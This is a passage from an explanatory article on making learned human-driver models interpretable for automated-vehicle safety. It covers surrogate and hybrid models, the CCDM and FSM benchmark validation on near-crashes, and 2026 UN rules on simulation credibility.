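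AIDA isn't fully interpretable either. A small neural network inside it determines which observations belong to each category, and the categories have no names, so Wei had to plot samples from them to work out what they meant. This was manageable with three observations, but it would be much harder with the dozens needed to describe a busy merge. The study also didn't examine information-seeking, because following a car gives a driver little reason to look for more information.

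### A formula at the end of the network

Another approach keeps the neural network but makes it drive through a formula. In the model built by Arbabi and colleagues, the network reads three seconds of traffic history and estimates the five IDM parameters for a particular driver. The IDM then calculates two accelerations, one as if the driver were following the car ahead and another as if she were following a car on the on-ramp. The network also estimates how much attention she pays to each car, and combines the two:

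acceleration = w_ahead · (acceleration for the car ahead) + w_ramp · (acceleration for the ramp car)

The two weights add up to 1. Suppose the car ahead would allow the driver to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², while the ramp car would require her to brake at 3 m/s². She brakes at 0.9 m/s² if w_ramp is 0.4, and at about 2.7 m/s² if it rises to 0.9. The five IDM parameters stay fixed throughout a predicted drive, but the attention weights can change at every step.

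This comes close to answering the engineer's question. In one example, a simulated driver ignored a car on the ramp until it moved in front of her, then braked hard. The model predicted the hard braking, and its estimated attention to the ramp car showed when the driver began to respond. If the engineer's network worked this way, the engineer could check whether its attention rose a second late.

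However, the attention weight combines two of her explanations. Arbabi and colleagues describe a driver with a weight near 1 as both attending to the ramp car and cooperating with it. A driver who sees the car but refuses to yield would have the same low weight as one who hasn't noticed it.

The researchers trained the model on about three hours of simulated driving by 1,500 drivers, then ran it 2,100 times in the same simulator. It collided in 0.9% of runs. An otherwise similar but less readable network, which output accelerations directly without the IDM, collided in 2.4%, and three other networks collided in 6.3% to 10.5%.

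But the simulated drivers followed the IDM, so the researchers had given the network the correct formula. In the calibrations by Punzo and colleagues, other versions of the formula usually described real drivers better. Arbabi and colleagues leave open how far their results would apply to real traffic.

The estimated parameters can also be wrong when the behaviour barely depends on them. In the example above, the model estimated the driver's desired speed, headway and comfortable braking correctly, but her maximum acceleration and minimum gap less accurately. The minimum gap matters mainly in traffic jams, so a poor estimate of it hardly affected the prediction.

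The engineer still cannot see how the network turns three seconds of traffic into parameters and attention weights. If the network gave a driver a headway of 0.6 seconds, the engineer could see that value but not what in the driver's recent movements had led to it.

### A penalty for departing from a formula

Mo and colleagues use the IDM during training but leave the network free to output any acceleration. They penalise it both for differing from recorded drivers and for differing from the formula:

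loss = α · average (network − human)² + (1 − α) · average (network − formula)²

The first average covers recorded situations. The second covers situations the researchers choose, which need no human response because the formula supplies the comparison. The network therefore receives some guidance even in situations that nobody recorded. The weight α determines how much the human data count, and at α = 1 the formula has no influence.

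In one version, the researchers first fit the formula to human drivers, then keep its parameters fixed while training the network. In the other, they train the parameters and the network together. The parameters appear only in the second average, so training fits them to the network's outputs and not directly to the recordings.

The penalty helps most when data are scarce. On simulated IDM drivers, it reduced the average squared error by 16.8% in emergency braking but by only 1.3% in steady cruising, which an ordinary network can learn easily. The best α was low for small training sets and approached 1 as they grew, so with large sets the network did best when it almost ignored the formula.

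Mo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the NGSIM recordings from US101 and I80, where the combined model predicted human driving better than either the network or the IDM alone. But their training sets had only 5 to 100 recorded moments, and on US101 they chose 50 car-following cases with similar driving styles. A company with millions of recorded moments might gain very little from adding the IDM.

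The parameters from the joint version are also hard to trust on real data. As the training set grew from 5 to 100 recorded moments, the estimated headway on US101 fell by about a third, from 0.74 to 0.50 seconds, and the maximum acceleration rose from 0.21 to 0.43 m/s². Even at the higher value, a driver would need more than half a minute to reach 15 m/s from a standstill. The researchers nevertheless say that the parameters were realistic and beginning to converge.

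The whole network that makes the predictions stays opaque. The formula is readable, but it describes the network only to the extent that the two agree, so the engineer would still have to measure the formula's fidelity to the network. With plenty of data and α close to 1, nothing in the training would keep the network close to the formula.

### Evidence accumulation in spiking neurons

The models so far give accelerations, but the engineer's question is about timing. Morando (2025), in *Akkumula*, builds evidence accumulation into a neural network by using spiking neurons. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number at every step, whereas a spiking neuron adds up its input and sends a signal only when the total reaches a threshold. With E for the accumulated evidence, each neuron follows this rule:

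E(t + Δt) = E(t) + [input(t) − ρ·E(t)] · Δt, with a spike when E exceeds 1

The leak ρ makes old evidence fade. In a constructed example with a steady input of 0.5 per second, a neuron without a leak spikes after 2 seconds. With a leak of 0.4 per second, it takes about 4 seconds. With a leak of 0.6, the total levels off at 0.83, so the neuron never spikes. A driver model with this mechanism can therefore respond to weak evidence late or not at all.

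Akkumula turns nine measurements, including the car's speed and position and the direction of the driver's gaze, into 45 learned features. A separate neuron accumulates each feature. When a neuron spikes, it can trigger a smooth new movement of the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. The model also learns ten numbers for each driver to represent their driving style. It learns all of its roughly 10,000 parameters together, so the modeller doesn't have to decide in advance that looming is the relevant evidence.

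Morando trained it on data from a test-track experiment in which 25 people made 256 trips, turning right across the path of a remotely controlled e-scooter. The model reproduced the general course of braking, accelerating and steering, including for a driver left out of the training data. The learned driving styles formed two groups, which may correspond to cautious and aggressive drivers. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that some drivers were more aggressive and didn't yield to the e-scooter.

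This is an early demonstration. Morando held out only one driver and used that driver's trips to choose which version of the model to keep, so those trips weren't an independent test. The study includes no other model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the spiking neurons reduce accuracy. The simulated driver also sometimes braked slightly earlier or later than the real one, which would be a problem for an engineer trying to explain a one-second delay.

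It is easy to see when each neuron spikes, but Morando acknowledges that the function of each neuron is unclear and that the learned features may be hard to interpret. An engineer could find out that neuron 31 spiked a second late without learning whether it was accumulating evidence about the e-scooter, the junction or the target speed. The features also bypass the accumulators to reach the movement controls, where they help determine the size of each movement.

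### Readable limits and an opaque policy

All of these models learn by copying recorded actions. Computational rationality is the theory that people behave about as well as their perceptual and physical limits allow, and it suggests a different way to train a driver model. *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, applies the theory with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can.

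The modeller chooses what the simulated person is rewarded for and which limits apply, such as blurred vision or the effort of walking. The network then learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward under those limits. The modeller uses the human data mainly to estimate the limits, such as how blurred the person's vision is.

A limit on perception can explain why a driver is cautious. Suppose a driver loses 1 point if she brakes a second earlier than necessary and 1,000 points if she hits a pedestrian. With perfect vision, she can safely wait until the last moment, so she would lose a point for nothing by braking early. If blurred vision gives late braking a 0.5% chance of a collision, she loses 5 points on average by waiting, so braking early is better. Her caution results from her eyesight and the penalty for a collision, so the model does not need a parameter for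 caution.

Wang's thesis begins by comparing four versions of a model of how pedestrians decide when to cross, with and without blurred vision and with and without an aversion to looming. The model reproduced how people's decisions depend on a car's speed and arrival time, and could explain those decisions as a sensible response to uncertain vision. Without blurred vision, adding the aversion to looming did not change the share of gaps the model accepted. A further study added the mechanics of walking, and the simulated pedestrians then balanced time pressure against effort as people do.

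Wang then added a driver in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), written with Dogar and Markkula. The driver and the pedestrian learn together, each adapting to the other. The researchers compared four versions of the model against recordings from a real crossing without traffic lights: one with no limits, one with visual limits, one with movement limits, and one with both. The version with both matched the recordings best. Movement limits made changes of speed smoother, while visual limits made both road users more cautious and braking less abrupt. The limits also vary across the simulated population, so the model can represent people who see or move differently.

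These comparisons explain the driving in a way that fitting a surrogate doesn't. If removing the visual limits and retraining the driver makes the braking more abrupt, the limits contributed to the gentler braking. But the modeller also chose the rewards, and a different combination of rewards and limits might produce the same driving.

The policy is still a neural network. The rewards and limits may explain why braking early is generally worthwhile, but they don't show what the network responded to in a particular scene. Training can also fail to find the best policy. A simulated driver might then brake late because it hadn't finished learning, and an engineer who assumed its policy was optimal would wrongly attribute the delay to limited vision.

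### Named concepts in a vehicle's planner

The concept-wrapper network in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* is the only approach here that researchers have tested on a real vehicle. It explains an automated vehicle's planner rather than a model of human drivers, though the planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving.

The original planner proposes several paths, scores each by how human-like it is, and picks the one with the highest score. The concept-wrapper network adds layers that make the score depend only on the probabilities of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The researchers trained only the new layers, both to recognise labelled scenes and to choose the same paths as the original planner.

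In simulation, the wrapped planner's results were within 1% of the original's on every measure. The concepts were unreliable, though. On average, a concept detected 77% of the scenes it was supposed to, but only 23% of its detections were correct.

The researchers then tested the car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver who could see the concept probabilities on a screen. They describe three situations:

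- The car repeatedly stopped just before a pick-up and drop-off area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car set off again.
- The car stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place.
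- The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started the automated driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner had been ignoring the cyclist and that a separate safety system had stopped the car.

The explanations therefore helped the driver predict that the car would move once it was away from the parked vehicles and that it might not plan safely around cyclists. The cyclist case is the most impressive because the car's behaviour alone gave no sign of a problem. The cone test is weaker evidence, because it showed that the cone wasn't the cause but not that the planner had mistaken something for a stopped vehicle. Since most detections are wrong, the stopped-vehicle concept may be responding to something its name doesn't describe.

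The researchers then ran an online study in which 120 people saw simulated versions of the three situations. One group received the concept explanations and the other received a generic one. Those who received the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impression (an average rating of 3.37, against 5.46 for the other group). The difference is large, but the study measured whether people gave up a wrong explanation and did not test whether they could predict what the car would do next.

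Everything before the concept layer stays opaque. The layer can show that the wrapped planner stopped because it detected a stopped vehicle, but not why it detected one. The engineer would also have trouble applying the method to her traffic model, because the method needs training scenes labelled with each concept. An annotator can tell from a recording that a car is close to a cyclist, but not whether its driver expected a merging car to yield.

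## When safety work needs an interpretable driver model

Building or fitting an interpretable model takes time, so the engineer should ask whether her work needs one. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, start from the goal that an automated vehicle should interact with people safely, efficiently and in a way they find satisfactory. A model of human behaviour must therefore be accurate in the aspects of behaviour that most affect those outcomes, but it can be crude about the rest.

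They describe human behaviour in any situation as a large range of feasible actions with a smaller range of preferred actions inside it. If an automated vehicle relies on a slightly wrong model, it may annoy another driver by forcing her to brake harder than she would like. If the model is badly wrong, the vehicle may leave her too little time for anyone to respond, and she may crash.

Markkula and Dogar suggest judging whether an aspect matters by asking how far a modeller could simplify it before interactions between people turned out differently. If you drove among cars that were all controlled by models, you might not notice the difference in plain car-following as long as the cars kept to normal speeds and didn't brake too hard. How the models perceive the gap would hardly matter to you. But if the car ahead never reacted late or braked hard, following it would be safer than following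 a person. An automated vehicle that used such a model to predict the cars ahead might not drive defensively enough. Markkula and Dogar think that adding rare late reactions and hard braking to the model could be enough to fix this, without a detailed theory of where drivers look.

For merging, the simulated drivers would also need to keep consistent goals, signal what they are about to do (with an indicator or their position in the lane), and respond when you signal. Markkula and Dogar call this list a hypothesis, since only experiments can show which items affect the outcome most.

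They don't require the model to be mechanistic. A learned driver model is good enough if it captures the aspects that matter, but it doesn't show which aspects those are. Until researchers identify them, nobody can know whether the model is fit for purpose. The engineer could know her network's realism score precisely without knowing whether its errors affect yielding, where they could cause a crash, or the exact speed of cars on an empty road, where they probably wouldn't.

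### Would more testing be enough?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that an interpretable model is unnecessary, because other road users respond only to what a car does. If the network's outputs are right wherever they matter, the sceptic would say, its internal workings make no difference to safety, and engineers should spend their time on more and better tests.

Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that it fails in fewer than one merge in 10,000, the engineer would need about 30,000 merges without a failure, all resembling those that occur in traffic. A simulator can run that many, but it will detect only the kinds of failure she has defined. If failure means behaving unlike a person, she also needs to know what people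 do in those merges.

On the opposite view, which follows from Rudin's objection to surrogates, high-stakes uses require models that are interpretable from the start. An expert can inspect such a model for absurd assumptions before running any tests. But a readable formula can be wrong about how people behave, and the expert can't discover that by reading it.

The weight each view deserves depends on what the model is for, and especially on whether anyone has recordings that could be used to find its errors.

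### On-board prediction

If an automated vehicle wrongly predicts what a nearby car will do, it can cause a crash within seconds. It may pull out in front of a car that it wrongly expects to yield. It may also wait on the ramp for a car that would have yielded, until the drivers behind it lose patience.

Output tests are strongest here because the vehicle's sensors record what the other driver does next, so every prediction can be checked. Suppose the network gave a 90% chance of yielding in each of 1,000 merges, and the other driver yielded in 850. Chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall of 50, so the developer would know that the network overestimates how often drivers yield.

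She might not know where the network is overconfident. If 100 of those merges were tight and drivers yielded in only 45 of them, the network was badly wrong in tight merges and almost exactly right in the other 900. A surrogate could help her find this error. If it reproduced the network's predictions without using the gap, she would have a reason to sort the merges by gap.

The logs are also limited to how people responded to what the vehicle actually did. If the vehicle always waited for a large gap, the logs contain no evidence of how drivers would have responded if it had taken a small one. Markkula and Dogar point out that some robots use a model of people to choose actions that will influence those people. A vehicle that plans to make another driver yield relies on predictions of how that driver will respond, and its logs may lack the data to test them.

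Developers should support the safety claim for on-board prediction by testing the network, because the vehicle acts on the network's predictions, not the surrogate's. If they installed an interpretable model instead, it would need the same tests.

### Simulated traffic for testing

A wrong driver model in simulation causes harm later by giving developers false confidence. If the simulated drivers always make room, an automated vehicle that forces its way into traffic will pass its tests. The opposite error costs money, since developers may spend months making the vehicle cope with drivers more aggressive than real ones.

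Comparing the simulated drivers with recordings can expose errors in how they handle ordinary driving. It is less useful when the automated vehicle does something that no driver in the recordings did, because the recordings don't show how people respond to it. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by putting people in a driving simulator, but not for every new manoeuvre.

A surrogate is most useful for finding out which behaviours to check. Markkula and Dogar suggest removing or changing one capability of a model at a time and seeing whether the interaction turns out differently. A cognitive surrogate has separate parameters to change, unlike the network. In a constructed example, the engineer runs the automated vehicle through 100,000 merges among cars driven by her surrogate:

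| Change to the simulated drivers | Collisions in 100,000 merges |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| They notice merging cars half a second later | 90 |
| They prefer to drive 10% slower | 21 |

The result depends heavily on when drivers notice a merging car and hardly at all on their preferred speed. The engineer should therefore compare the network's response times with those of people before she compares their speeds. She can also check the finding without the surrogate by delaying the network's information about merging cars by half a second and counting the collisions again. If the number barely changes, the finding applies only to the surrogate.

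The engineer should base her safety claim on the network if the network drove the simulated cars. If she had used the surrogate instead, she would have to show that the surrogate itself is human-like.

Some researchers build readable models for this purpose directly. BERTHA, a research project funded by the European Union, is developing a probabilistic driver model based largely on Bayesian belief networks, in which named variables affect one another with stated probabilities. The project intends developers to use the model to test automated vehicles in simulation among human-like drivers, and as a reference for designing automated driving that other road users find predictable. The model describes people and is an alternative to a learned driver model, not a surrogate for one. Its readability would help developers change one assumption at a time, as in the example above, but they would still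 have to compare its behaviour with recordings.

### Human benchmark models

A human benchmark model sets the standard that an automated vehicle has to meet, so an error in the model changes the standard for every vehicle judged against it. Regulators have already adopted two such models in an annex to UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. These systems keep a car in its lane on a motorway and control its speed. Both models are meant to represent a "competent and careful" human driver, and they provide guidance on which crashes count as preventable. The automated system should avoid any crash that the model avoids in simulation. If the model crashes, the system only has to make the crash less severe.

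The models cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. Both models respond only by braking. Experts wrote their rules by hand, so neither model is a surrogate of a neural network. The rules are also published, so anyone can see how the models work. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested whether the models behave like human drivers when another car cuts in.

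In the competent and careful driver model (CCDM), the simulated driver ignores a car in the next lane while it stays within 0.375 m of the centre of that lane. Once the car moves farther than that, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The driver brakes only if they would reach the other car in less than 2 s at the current closing speed. Deceleration rises over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop, and stays at that level.

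The total delay of 1.15 s is the same however quickly the other car moves over. In a constructed example, the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide, so its side starts 0.85 m from the lane marking. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it moves 0.375 m before the CCDM detects the movement and about 0.58 m more before the CCDM can brake, which puts it 0.1 m over the line. If it swerves at 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 m into the lane when the braking starts.

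The Fuzzy Safety Model, or FSM, predicts the paths of both cars and responds in proportion to the risk. It first checks whether the other car might enter its path and whether the distance between them is unsafe. If so, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score measures how far the situation is from careful driving, and the critical score measures how close it is to a crash. Fuzzy logic is a way of letting a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" be partly true, which is why the scores can take values in between. While the critical score is zero, the rule is:

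deceleration = 4 m/s² × proactive score

A proactive score of 0.25 produces gentle braking at 1 m/s². When the critical score rises above zero, the braking can reach 6 m/s².

### Testing the benchmarks on real near-crashes

The test cases came from a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in six regions of the United States. A search found 685 suitable events, all but three of them near-crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of these and kept 51, excluding those where the driver was distracted, steered instead of braking, or was moving very slowly. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed 38 of those 51 well enough to use, mostly by manually drawing boxes around the other car in the video.

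For each event, they replaced the human driver's braking with a constant speed from the moment the car began to slow. They then let each model take over when it triggered braking, while the other car followed its recorded path. This let them compare each model with a real driver in the same situation. They also simulated the events with no braking, and 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

| | CCDM | FSM |
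|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later (median) | 0.7 s earlier (median) |
| Braked later than the human driver | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The real drivers had avoided a crash in all of these events. In all three of the CCDM's crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. Olleja and colleagues attribute the late braking to the two rules in the constructed example. The CCDM waits for the other car to reach a certain position and then waits for a fixed time, so, unlike people, it can't respond sooner when a situation is more urgent.

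The CCDM crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a response, or 13%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The study also selected near-crashes, so all of its human drivers had avoided crashing. Olleja and colleagues think this made little difference, because so few of the events they started with were crashes. Part of the half-second delay may also come from how they defined the start of braking. They counted a person as responding when the car's deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², which a driver can achieve by easing off the accelerator, while the CCDM can only brake hard or not at all.

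Even so, the makeup of the human sample makes the CCDM look worse. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe the sample is closer to average drivers, or slightly less safe ones, than to the competent and careful driver in the regulation. The CCDM brakes later than these drivers did, so it is hard to defend as a benchmark.

The FSM is harder to judge for the same reason. A careful driver ought to brake earlier than an average one, so some of the FSM's early braking may be what the regulation intends. But in five events it braked more than 2 s before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. When Mattas and colleagues, who developed the FSM, applied it to ordinary motorway driving in Germany, it often braked for cars that never left their lane.

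The CCDM's error could make the standard too lenient, and the FSM's could make it too strict. An automated system judged against the CCDM could crash in situations that people survive, and the crash would count as unpreventable. To illustrate the FSM's error, Olleja and colleagues imagine a car that drifts slightly towards the lane marking and suddenly changes lane a second or two later. The FSM slows down at the drift and avoids the crash. A careful person might reasonably ignore the drift and then have no time to stop, yet the crash would count as preventable.

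These models show that a readable model can still be inaccurate. Anyone could read the CCDM's rules, but it took recordings of near-crashes to show that they describe people badly. Readability did help afterwards, because the fixed delay is written into the model, so Olleja and colleagues could identify it as a cause of the late braking and suggest a repair, such as taking the other car's sideways speed into account. Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), develops a definition of when a lane change begins that uses sideways speed as well as position.

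### A benchmark based on surprise

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has developed a different kind of reference model. It is called NIEON because it represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This standard excludes drunk and distracted driving, so it is stricter than one based on the average driver.

Olleja and colleagues describe NIEON as a surprise-based model. The driver has expectations about what others will do, and when events violate them, the response begins with a change of belief. Surprise plays a similar role in Schumann and colleagues' collision-avoidance model.

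The two cut-ins from the constructed example illustrate the difference from Regulation 157's models. The slow drift at first looks like normal driving within a lane, so a surprise-based driver would take some time to conclude that a lane change was under way. The swerve violates the driver's expectations almost at once, so the driver should respond sooner. The CCDM allows 1.15 s for both cut-ins, while the FSM may brake for the drift before it becomes surprising.

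Olleja and colleagues recommend considering the NIEON approach for future benchmarks, but they did not run it on their 38 near-crashes, so their study doesn't show whether it would have done better. Its result also depends on what the modeller assumes a driver expects, so part of the difficulty shifts to choosing those assumptions.

### Could a network or a surrogate be the benchmark?

A learned driver model might predict people's braking better than any of these, but a benchmark has to represent a particular kind of driver. Regulators chose "competent and careful", perhaps because they don't consider the average driver good enough. A network trained on everybody's driving learns from both careful and careless people, and its training data contain few near-crashes. If it braked late when another car cut in, a regulator could not tell whether the delay reflected the limits of an attentive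 person or the habits of inattentive ones.

The benchmark also has to suit the decision it informs. Olleja distinguishes models of one driver, which suit a pass-or-fail test, from models of a whole population, which can help estimate how many crashes or injuries a system would prevent. A network that reproduces the variety among drivers could suit the second task but be a poor choice for the first.

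A surrogate could show what kind of driver a network resembles. If it fitted well only with a fixed delay, for example, the regulator would know to check whether the network responds faster when a situation is more urgent. But the surrogate should not become the benchmark just because it matches the network closely, since it would inherit the network's departures from human driving. The benchmark should be a model that researchers have compared directly with people in near-crashes and, where possible, in crashes. Of the four uses, this one has the strongest case for an interpretable model, because regulators, manufacturers and the public have to agree on which driver the standard describes. However, the CCDM shows that an interpretable model is not sufficient by itself.

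### Diagnosis after a failure

After a crash, investigators may ask whether a careful person could have avoided it, which they can answer with a benchmark model. They may also ask why the network behaved as it did. Engineers need that second answer to fix the network, and a wrong answer leads to the wrong repair.

Suppose her network brakes late for a merging car and the simulated cars collide. A surrogate attributes the delay to late detection, so she adds more recordings of cars on ramps to the training data. When she runs the same merge again, the cars don't collide. But if the network braked late because it accepts small gaps, the extra recordings may have changed its behaviour in that kind of merge and left the fault everywhere else.

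Repeating a single output test can show that a failure is gone, but not that its cause has been fixed. The engineer would also have to test other situations in which the same cause should produce a failure, and she needs an explanation of the failure to identify them. If the cause is late detection, for example, the network should also respond late to cars emerging from side roads.

A surrogate contributes most to diagnosis, where it turns a vague complaint into competing predictions. The evidence for the diagnosis still has to come from the network, through new probes, altered inputs or activations, or retraining. Diagnosis is easier when the driver model has separate beliefs and preferences. For example, Wei replaced AIDA's learned expectations to test a suspected cause of its collision.

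### The four uses compared

| Use | Harm from a wrong model | Can output tests detect it? | What a surrogate adds | What should carry the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board prediction | The vehicle pulls out in front of someone, or waits too long. | Mostly, because the vehicle sees what happens next. Responses to actions it never takes remain untested. | Suggestions about where predictions may fail. | The network |
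| Simulated traffic | Developers trust a vehicle that has passed tests that were too easy. | In ordinary driving. Human responses to unusual manoeuvres are often missing. | Separate parameters to vary, which show what the test results depend on. | The network, if it drives the simulated cars |
| Human benchmark | The standard becomes too lenient or too strict for every vehicle. | Yes, with recordings of near-crashes and crashes, which are scarce. | A description of the kind of driver a network resembles. | An explicit model that researchers have validated against people |
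| Diagnosis after a failure | The engineer repairs the wrong thing and the failure returns elsewhere. | They show whether the failure has gone, but not why it happened. | Competing explanations with different predictions. | Experiments on the network |

A safety claim should not rest on the surrogate in any of these uses just because the surrogate matches the network. The surrogate is most useful for diagnosis and for deciding what to test, and least useful for on-board prediction, where predictions can be continually checked against what actually happens.

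### What regulators require in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists the version under a 1958 agreement as UN Regulation 185. Countries in that agreement accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a vehicle approved in one country in the others.

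The other version is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't include mutual recognition. It matters mainly for the United States, Canada and China, which aren't parties to the earlier agreement. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), all three voted for it, as did the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and others, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. In January, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), had asked for public comments on the draft, partly to consider how it might relate to future American rules.

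The rules were probably not yet in force in early October. In an AFP report published in the Korea Herald as *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the proposal, said he expected them to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption but named no official for that estimate.

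According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle can handle the whole task of driving. WAM reports that the tools used for virtual testing must meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs just before the vote added a requirement to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limitations.

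The summaries list duties to test, document and validate, but none to make a driver model interpretable. If a manufacturer used the engineer's network to simulate traffic for its safety case, it would need evidence that the simulation is credible for the claims it supports. It would presumably have to report, as a limitation, that the simulated drivers brake a second late in merges, but it could report this accurately without knowing the cause.

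The new rules keep a competent and careful human driver as the minimum standard, but they seem to give manufacturers more freedom in applying it. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept for comparison, whatever the vehicle's technology. Manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the concept, taking account of differences between countries. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver model, judge its behaviour in other ways or combine approaches, and no approach counts as better by default. Any human driver data they use must be suitably selected, processed and interpreted.

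Under that text, a manufacturer could propose a learned driver model as its benchmark if it could justify the choice. It would have to explain how the benchmark represents a competent and careful driver, which would be hard with a network whose behaviour nobody can describe. This duty might be the closest the rules come to requiring interpretability, but a manufacturer might also meet it with a careful account of the training data and test results. The text is guidance and was still under negotiation in the summer. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a session in mid-September for submitting a revised draft.

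The European Union already had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Regulation 2022/1426, issued by the European Commission, includes criteria for judging results from virtual tests. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has published technical guidance on assessing the credibility of the simulation tools. In March, the European Commission (2026) adopted an amendment that added specifications for automated valet parking.

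Credibility assessment also applies to less automated cars. The UNECE regulation on driver control assistance systems, which leave the human driver responsible, has an annex of principles for assessing simulation tools. In all these cases, a tool is credible if it is good enough to support the particular claim a manufacturer wants to make. Simulated drivers that behave realistically in steady traffic could provide credible evidence about fuel use or comfort in such traffic, but worthless evidence about collisions during merges.
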